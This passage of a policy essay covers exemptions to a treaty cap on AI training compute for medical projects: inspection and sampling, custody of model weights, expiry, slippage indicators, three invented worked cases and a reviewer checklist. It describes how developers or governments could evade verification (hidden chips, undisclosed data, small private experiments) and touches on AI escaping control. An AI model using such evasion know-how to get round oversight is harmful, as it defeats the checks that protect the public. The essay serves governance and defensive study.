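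Inspectors cannot read 10 trillion tokens, but they can check random samples. If a developer has hidden general text in 0.1% of the records, a sample of 10,000 records will almost certainly include some of it. If the hidden share is 0.001%, the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling can therefore reveal a large body of forbidden data but will probably miss a small, carefully chosen one. Inspectors must draw the samples themselves from the data that actually enter the computers.

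Inspectors should stay at the site during training. Scher points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen parts of the training to check that the result matches what the developer reported. Rerunning 1% of the tuberculosis run would take 1,000 H100s about 21 hours.

The hospitals should save a copy of the model after every tenth of the run, or about every nine days with 1,000 H100s, and give it to testers. The MIRI draft entitles officials to such copies and lets them order a pause if they see worrying abilities. The exemption should state in advance which results will stop the run, because Miotti found that companies' policies often don't specify this. For the tuberculosis model, such results could include useful advice on making a pathogen more contagious, or skill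 at programming, which no tuberculosis task requires.

Testers should also check, as Scher suggests, whether a model performs much better than expected from its size and approved methods. If it does, the developer may have used undeclared data or a forbidden method.

Passing these tests is limited evidence of safety. Miotti notes that nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities, and that developers have often discovered what a system can do long after releasing it.

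### Custody, use and publication

An exemption cannot really end if copies of the model exist outside the facility that runs it. The hospitals could own the tuberculosis model while a secure facility kept the only copies. Researchers would send questions to the model and receive answers, as customers of AI companies do today.

Governments could also divide control of the model. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a project whose founding members would each hold part of the encrypted parameters. In its example, six of the nine members would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model, and each would have access to switches that shut down the data centers. The same arrangement could protect a medical model, although the project would try to build superintelligence, which a cap exists to prevent. It works best while the model is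 in storage, because the facility has to put the pieces together whenever researchers use it.

The permission should name a purpose, such as designing tuberculosis drugs, and require users to identify themselves. The facility should record every request and remove patients' names before inspectors see the records. Further training should require new approval because it could change what the model can do. Training another model on its answers should also require new approval, since this can transfer many of the same abilities.

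The hospitals should publish their drug molecules and trial results, including failures, but not the model's parameters. A drug regulator can judge a molecule from laboratory and trial data without seeing the model that designed it. The hospitals should publish details of the training method only after a safety review. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a technique for getting the same ability from a smaller model could also make the largest models much more capable.

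Secrecy harms the science because other researchers cannot repeat the work. The facility could reduce this harm by letting a few outside scientists run their own checks on the model there.

### Expiry, renewal and revocation

Permission to train should end when the run reaches its approved FLOP limit. Permission to use the model can end before a drug is approved, because researchers need the model mainly at the design stage. Insilico averaged 13 months for that stage, so two years would leave some room for delay.

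A sunset clause could allow two two-year renewals and then end the exemption permanently, much as the American law on medical uranium limited its extensions. Each renewal should require a new vote, so that the exemption lapses if nobody defends it.

At each renewal, reviewers should check again whether a legal model could do the work. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match the tuberculosis model after one year, although the treaty's research restrictions are meant to slow such progress. For the same reason, a second run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later could produce a much more capable model than the original, so it should count as a new application, not a renewal.

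An inspector should be able to pause a project immediately, and the regulator should then decide within a fixed time whether to revoke the exemption. Grounds for revocation should include undeclared data, missing copies of the model, and use outside the approved purpose. A drug trial could continue after revocation, since manufacturers do not need the model once they know the molecule. Doctors who use an exempted model for diagnosis would lose it at once, so the applicant should name a legal substitute in advance. Inspectors can watch the facility delete every known copy but cannot prove that no others exist.

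### What inspectors can and cannot verify

Inspectors are in the strongest position when they know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, controls on the chips, and reruns of declared work could together prevent violations at a monitored site. If doubts remain, the operator can cut power to the whole site from one place. An exempted run at a declared facility is therefore relatively easy to supervise, and a regulator should not allow one anywhere else.

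Some of the tools for supervising an exemption are not ready. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose chips that enforce a limit on total operations or stop working when their license expires. Such a chip could end the tuberculosis run at exactly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But they acknowledge that these mechanisms need more work, and Scher and colleagues think it could take another two to five years to make them secure against a government that cheats in secret, so inspectors have to be present until then.

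Hidden chips are a much harder problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and it attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million have smaller or unknown owners. If 0.1% of that last group were in one place and as fast as H100s, they could train the tuberculosis model in under four weeks. The site would draw only three or four megawatts, too little for satellites to find it reliably. Refusing a medical exemption would not remove this danger, but a method published by an exempted project could make such a site more productive.

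Research is even easier to hide. Scher considers experiments on fewer than eight H100s effectively undetectable, so a scientist could leave an exempted project with a new idea and test it in private. Interviews and whistleblower rewards might help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also expects AI systems to do much or all of this research by the time a treaty takes effect, and they are easier to copy and hide than human researchers.

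Inspectors are also less able to check how people use a finished model than whether someone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues do not know how reliable monitoring of use would be, or whether it would still work on more capable models. This is another reason to exempt narrow models first, since users can misuse a DNA model in fewer ways than a general-purpose one.

Politics may limit inspectors more than technology does. Under the MIRI draft, inspecting a suspected site requires the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections that a country cannot refuse, but according to Scher, no member has ever demanded one. An applicant for an exemption and its government should both have to accept unannounced inspections from the start.

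### Signs of slippage

A regulator can measure whether exemptions are spreading. Nobody has data showing when each sign of spread becomes worrying, so the trigger points in this table are only suggestions. The regulator should set its own trigger points before granting the first exemption, because it will later be tempted to excuse the decisions it has made.

| Sign | What to measure each year | Innocent explanation | When to investigate |
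|---|---|---|---|
| Easier approval | share of applications approved | applicants have learned what qualifies | above 50% for two years |
| Growing total | FLOP in all exempted runs | projects cover more diseases | above a budget fixed in advance |
| Larger runs | FLOP in the largest exempted run | more medical data are available | more than double the previous record |
| Permanent exemptions | share of expiring exemptions renewed | drug design is taking longer than planned | above 50% |
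| Use outside medicine | share of sampled requests with another purpose | reviewers misread some requests | above 2% |
| Hasty review | median days from application to decision | reviewers have gained experience | less than half the first year's figure |
| Reliance on precedent | share of applications that cite earlier approvals as a reason | the projects really are alike | any rise for two years |
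| General AI companies | share of approvals that go to them or their partners | they have the best engineers | above 25% |

An approval rate based on only a few applications can be misleading. If the regulator approves two of eight applications one year and six of eight the next, the rate has tripled, but a change that large would happen by chance about one time in eight. The regulator should also count withdrawn applications, because if staff quietly advise weak applicants to withdraw, the approval rate will look high even though the standard is strict.

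Total FLOP is harder to explain away. A yearly budget of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow three runs the size of the tuberculosis model. Ten such runs would use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly as much as training Llama 3.1 took. The total shows how much computing capacity has come to depend on the exemption, but it does not measure direct risk, because ten small models are less dangerous than one large one.

To measure use outside medicine, inspectors could read a random sample of 1,000 requests. If 30 have nothing to do with the approved purpose, the share among all requests is probably between 2% and 4%. Inspectors should also assess how serious each of the 30 is, since a nurse's question about holiday pay matters less than a request for help with training another AI system.

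An office that does not grant exemptions should collect these figures and publish them with the reasons for every decision. If two signs pass their trigger points in the same year, the regulator should stop granting exemptions until outside reviewers have found out why.

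## Three requests decided from start to finish

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training at 10²³, as the MIRI draft does, and lets its members approve medical projects one at a time. The three requests to the regulator below are invented, and so are the estimates, except for figures credited to a source or carried over from earlier calculations.

For each request, the reviewer compares the expected lives saved with the expected deaths from direct risk and erosion risk. If the cap lowers extinction risk by 5 percentage points, each 0.001 percentage point added to its chance of collapse adds 4,100 expected deaths. The erosion figures are the difference between approving and refusing, so a negative figure means that refusing would weaken the cap more.

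### A genome model for rare diseases

A group of children's hospitals wants to train a DNA model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model would help them design gene therapies and find the mutations that cause rare diseases. The training run is twice the cap, so it needs an exemption. But Evo 2, which anyone can download, was trained with more compute, so the reviewer should first ask why the hospitals don't fine-tune it instead.

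The post-training limit would let the hospitals fine-tune the largest version of Evo 2 on about 410 billion DNA letters, enough for 130 complete human genomes. If they used only the roughly 1% of the genome that codes for proteins, they could include about 13,000 patients. Suppose they have tried this, and the fine-tuned model finds harmful mutations inside genes but misses many outside them. They now have a medical task that a legal model fails. A new model of the same size, trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could learn from about 2,700 complete genomes.

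The case still has a weakness. Any two people's DNA is about 99.9% identical, so the hospitals might do nearly as well by training only on the parts that differ between patients. In the middle estimate, therefore, only a fifth of the time gained is due to the exemption.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from the diseases | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Share the therapies would avert | 10% | 20% | 30% |
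| Years gained | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Share that depends on exceeding the cap | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Expected lives saved | 5 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Expected deaths from direct risk | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Expected deaths from erosion | −4,100 | 0 | 4,100 |

The middle estimate of the chance of success is about half the usual approval rate for gene therapies that enter phase 1, because the hospitals don't yet have a therapy to test.

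A DNA model has almost no chance of escaping human control, so its direct risk is mostly misuse. The middle figure assumes a 1 in 10 million chance that the model helps someone cause an outbreak as deadly as COVID-19, which caused more than 20 million excess deaths according to *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024). The risk is this low only if the hospitals leave out viruses that infect people and keep the model in a secure facility.

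The decision depends on how much approval would erode the cap. If approval makes collapse more likely by about 1 in 4 million, the expected loss offsets the 100 lives saved. Nobody can estimate a chance that small, so the reviewer can only judge whether approval or refusal would weaken the cap more. Other developers would learn from an approval that the cap can move. Refusal would make the cap look arbitrary, because the hospitals would be forbidden to build something smaller than a model already on thousands of computers. These effects may roughly cancel out, so the middle figure for erosion is zero.

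On the middle figures, the regulator should approve the run, but the decision is close. It would reverse if the reviewer concluded that approval would weaken the cap more than refusal would, for instance because several AI companies were waiting to cite the approval.

The treaty's members would do best to approve only this run and, in the same vote, adopt a rule that no exempted DNA model may use more computation than Evo 2 did. Later applicants could rely on that rule, but not for a larger model or one trained on text. The hospitals would have to start from random parameters, rent time at a monitored site, and let testers check whether the model repeats patients' DNA, since that could identify the patients.

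The run would take about two months on 1,000 H100s. If it starts on March 1, 2027, permission to train should end after 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP or on May 30, whichever comes first. Permission to use the model should last until March 1, 2029, and be renewable at most twice, for two years each time.

### A general-purpose model for cancer

An AI company wants to train a general-purpose model with 10²⁷ FLOP and promises that it will produce new cancer treatments. The run would use 1,000 times as much compute as the cap allows and about 27 times as much as Llama 3.1's training run. It would take 100,000 H100s more than nine months.

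The company has not named a task in cancer research that existing models cannot do. Researchers can keep using those models and build narrow ones below the cap. At the prices in the MIRI draft, the company's chips would cost about $3.1 billion, which could instead fund the development of two or three cancer drugs, including the cost of failed candidates.

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, which makes the possible benefit large:

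| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from cancer | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share the treatments would avert | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Years gained | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 12% | 34% |
| Share that depends on exceeding the cap | 10% | 25% | 90% |
| Expected lives saved | 200 | 15,000 | 1.2 million |
| Expected deaths from direct risk | 82,000 | 8.2 million | 82 million |
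| Expected deaths from erosion | 410,000 | 8.2 million | 82 million |

The chances of success are based on the company taking one, three or ten drugs into human trials, each with the usual 4.1% chance for a cancer drug. The figures for the direct risk of extinction, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, are pure guesses. But a reviewer who thinks the cap is worth having can hardly treat the risk as negligible, because the cap exists to stop this kind of system.

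Erosion risk is also high, because rival governments would want a similar model. Granting the request would raise the chance that the cap collapses by 2 percentage points in the middle estimate, 0.1 in the low estimate and 20 in the high estimate.

The regulator should refuse the request. On the middle figures, the model would cause about 1,100 times as many deaths as it would prevent. The company's case succeeds only if the reviewer accepts its best figures for the benefit and the lowest figures for both risks.

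No plausible change to the benefit alone would reverse the decision, because the middle estimates of harm total 16.4 million lives, more than cancer kills in a year. Removing the direct risk alone would still leave 8.2 million. Both harms would shrink if advanced AI were over 1,000 times less dangerous than the reviewer assumes, but anyone with good evidence of that should ask the treaty's members to raise the cap for everyone, not to exempt one company.

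The regulator grants no exemption, so it has no conditions or end date to set. The company can apply again if it names a task, shows that existing models fail at it, and replaces the general-purpose model with a narrow one.

### How long pandemic vaccines take

The third request comes during a pandemic. A vaccine developer wants to use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the cap, to train a model on virus proteins, and needs an answer within three days. With 10,000 H100s, training would take about nine days. The reviewer has to find out whether the design step is delaying the vaccine.

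Designing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took a small fraction of the time needed to get it authorized. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports that Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the vaccine's sequence two days after Chinese authorities shared the virus's genome. The design itself took 36 hours, according to *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) by CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics. Clinical Trials Arena dates the first batch of doses to February 7, 2020, and Moderna counts 11 months from the published genome to emergency authorization in the United States.

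| Step for Moderna's vaccine | Date | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities share the genome | January 11, 2020 | 0 |
| Scientists settle the design | January 13 | 2 |
| Moderna finishes the first batch | February 7 | 27 |
| First volunteer gets a dose | March 16 | 65 |
| FDA authorizes emergency use | December 18 | 342 |

Manufacturing then limited how many people could get the vaccine. Moderna told the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021) that it had delivered 17.8 million doses to the US government by the end of 2020. At two doses per person, that was enough for fewer than 3% of Americans.

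The world's first COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days to develop. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission*, which the G7 and G20 support, sets out a plan to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. Meeting that target would have saved 226 days on COVID-19. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved two of those 226 days, less than 1%. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress, judges that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas" (IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026)).

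An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is now testing the plan. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks, and it has no approved vaccine. WHO declared an international emergency on May 17, 2026 (IPPS, *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus*, 2026).

Design and manufacture were fast again. The Serum Institute of India took two weeks to make enough of an Oxford University vaccine for the first trials. By July 23 it had stockpiled about 620,000 doses, while researchers were still recruiting 50 volunteers for the first safety trial (Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials*). The first participants in the trial testing whether the vaccine prevents the disease got their doses on November 30, 130 days later. By then the outbreak had caused more than 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000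 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

Even a vaccine that needed no design work was slow to reach patients. Ervebo, which doctors already use against the more common Ebola virus, might also protect against Bundibugyo. WHO's advisers did not give it priority in May. They changed their minds at the end of July after seeing new data, and its trial began in October.

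In its account of the first 100 days, CEPI attributes some of the delay to moving samples, agreeing terms across borders and finding laboratories for animal tests. CEPI's emergency funding was also $128 million short, according to Lurie and Kelland (2026) in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*. Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Realising the 100 Days Mission*, studied preparations more broadly and concluded that the main barriers are often "operational rather than technical".

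The vaccine developer has two good replies. One is that scientists could design these vaccines quickly because they had studied related viruses for years. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* gives this as a key reason for the speed of COVID-19 vaccines. A vaccine against a virus from an unfamiliar family might be much harder to design, and decades of work on HIV have produced no licensed vaccine.

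The other reply is that AI may design a better vaccine, even if it saves no time. IPPS reports that VaxSeer, an AI system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chose better flu vaccine strains than WHO did in nine of ten past seasons. But VaxSeer already exists, so using it requires no exemption.

### The pandemic request

Barnsley and colleagues estimate how many COVID-19 deaths earlier vaccination would have prevented. They modeled the pandemic in 180 countries and territories, excluding China, and supposed that vaccination had begun 232 days earlier but spread at the same pace. This would have prevented 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, or about 36,000 for each day gained. If governments had also lifted restrictions sooner, it would have prevented 5.76 million, or about 25,000 a day.

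These are averages, and a day gained just before a large wave saves more lives than one gained after it. The size of the outbreak matters even more. Bundibugyo virus killed roughly 30 people a day in November, so a vaccine developer could not claim anywhere near 36,000 lives a day for that outbreak.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted per day gained | 25,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
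| Days gained | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Chance that ordinary design fails and the model succeeds | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Share that depends on exceeding the cap | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Expected lives saved | 0 | 10,800 | 288,000 |
| Expected deaths from direct risk | 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected deaths from erosion | −41,000 | 41,000 | 410,000 |

The low estimate is zero because it assumes that scientists would design a vaccine as quickly as they did for COVID-19. If the design takes two days, a model that takes nine days to train would be ready a week after the vaccine had been designed.

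A vaccine-design model carries more direct risk than the genome model because it has to learn about viruses that infect people. IPPS cites an assessment that almost one in four of the most advanced biological AI tools raises immediate concerns about misuse. The middle figure is based on a 1 in 20,000 chance that someone steals or misuses the model and causes another pandemic like COVID-19.

Approval could erode the cap by encouraging other developers to call their own projects urgent, but refusal during a pandemic could also erode it by turning the public against it. The middle estimate is that approval adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of collapse.

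On these figures, the regulator should refuse the training run for now and give vaccine developers access to existing models the same day. The developers can also train protein models below the cap, as Biohub did with ESMC. Money and staff should go to trials and factories.

The decision reverses if the chance in the table's third row rises from 2% to about 8%, with everything else at its middle value. The regulator should therefore set a date to decide again, such as two weeks later, and approve the run if none of the early vaccine designs works in animals by then. Inspectors can prepare the site in the meantime, so that training could start immediately after approval. Each day of waiting adds about 360 expected deaths on the middle figures, far fewer than the 36,000 the developer might claim.

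If the run goes ahead, it should be under an emergency approval that covers one model at one monitored site. Permission to train should end after 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or 30 days. Only named vaccine teams should be able to use the model, and their access should end after six months or when WHO declares the emergency over, whichever comes first, unless members vote to extend it once.

It would be better to consider this model before the pandemic. IPPS thinks much of AI's value lies in work done between pandemics, such as building libraries of possible vaccines. *Preparing for the 100 days mission* (Bennett and Embry, 2025) proposes taking such vaccines into early human trials in advance.

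### Two reviewers with different priorities

Suppose one reviewer gives great weight to the rule and uses the high figure for erosion in every case. Another, who cares more about current patients, uses the middle figures for risk but counts each patient's life as ten lives.

| Request | Reviewer who puts the rule first | Reviewer who puts patients first |
|---|---|---|
| Genome model | refuses: 100 lives against 4,102 | approves: 1,000 against 2 |
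| General-purpose model | refuses: 15,000 against 90 million | refuses: 150,000 against 16.4 million |
| Pandemic vaccine model | refuses: 10,800 against 411,000 | approves: 108,000 against 42,000 |

Both refuse the general-purpose model. The patients' advocate would have to count each cancer patient as about 1,100 people to approve it.

The reviewers disagree about the genome model. The first objects to making an exception on request but has little against DNA models themselves. If the treaty's members adopted the ceiling for DNA models before any hospital applied, that reviewer could probably accept a run below it. Both would want the hospitals to try fine-tuning Evo 2 first, since this costs little and might make the larger run unnecessary.

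The reviewers' disagreement about the pandemic depends on whether laboratories already have a promising vaccine design, which they can check. If laboratories have one, the run saves nobody and both reviewers should refuse it. If every early design has failed, the second reviewer's case becomes much stronger, and the first has to ask whether the cap would survive a refusal. Neither has any reason to delay access to existing models.

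### A reviewer's checklist

1. What exactly will the applicant train, on what data, and with how many FLOP in total? Return an application that doesn't say.
2. Does the project train a model or only use one? Using a finished model needs no exemption.
3. Which medical task have finished models, fine-tuning and a smaller run all failed? If the applicant can't name one, refuse.
4. What is holding the treatment up? If the answer is trials, factories or money, a larger model will not help much.
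5. What are the low, middle and high values for each part of the benefit, and where does each number come from? Credit the exemption only with what a legal model could not do.
6. What else could the model do? Treat a model that learns ordinary language as general-purpose until tests show otherwise.
7. Could someone use it to make a pathogen or toxin? Have testers fine-tune it before anyone else can.
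8. Who could cite this approval next, and for what? Name them.
9. Would refusal weaken the cap more than approval? Explain how.
10. What is the break-even risk? Divide the expected lives saved by 8.2 billion, and ask whether the total added risk is really lower.
11. Which input would reverse the decision? If evidence about it is on the way, compare the value of waiting with the lives that waiting would cost.
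12. Would a reviewer with the opposite priorities agree? If not, look for a condition that both could accept.
13. What is the narrowest form of permission that would do the job? If many similar requests are likely, ask the treaty's members for a written clause first.
14. Where will the training take place, who will inspect it, who will hold the model, and which test results will stop the run?
15. On what dates do permission to train and permission to use the model end, and how many renewals are possible?
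16. Has the regulator published the decision, the reasons and the estimates, so that others can check them later?
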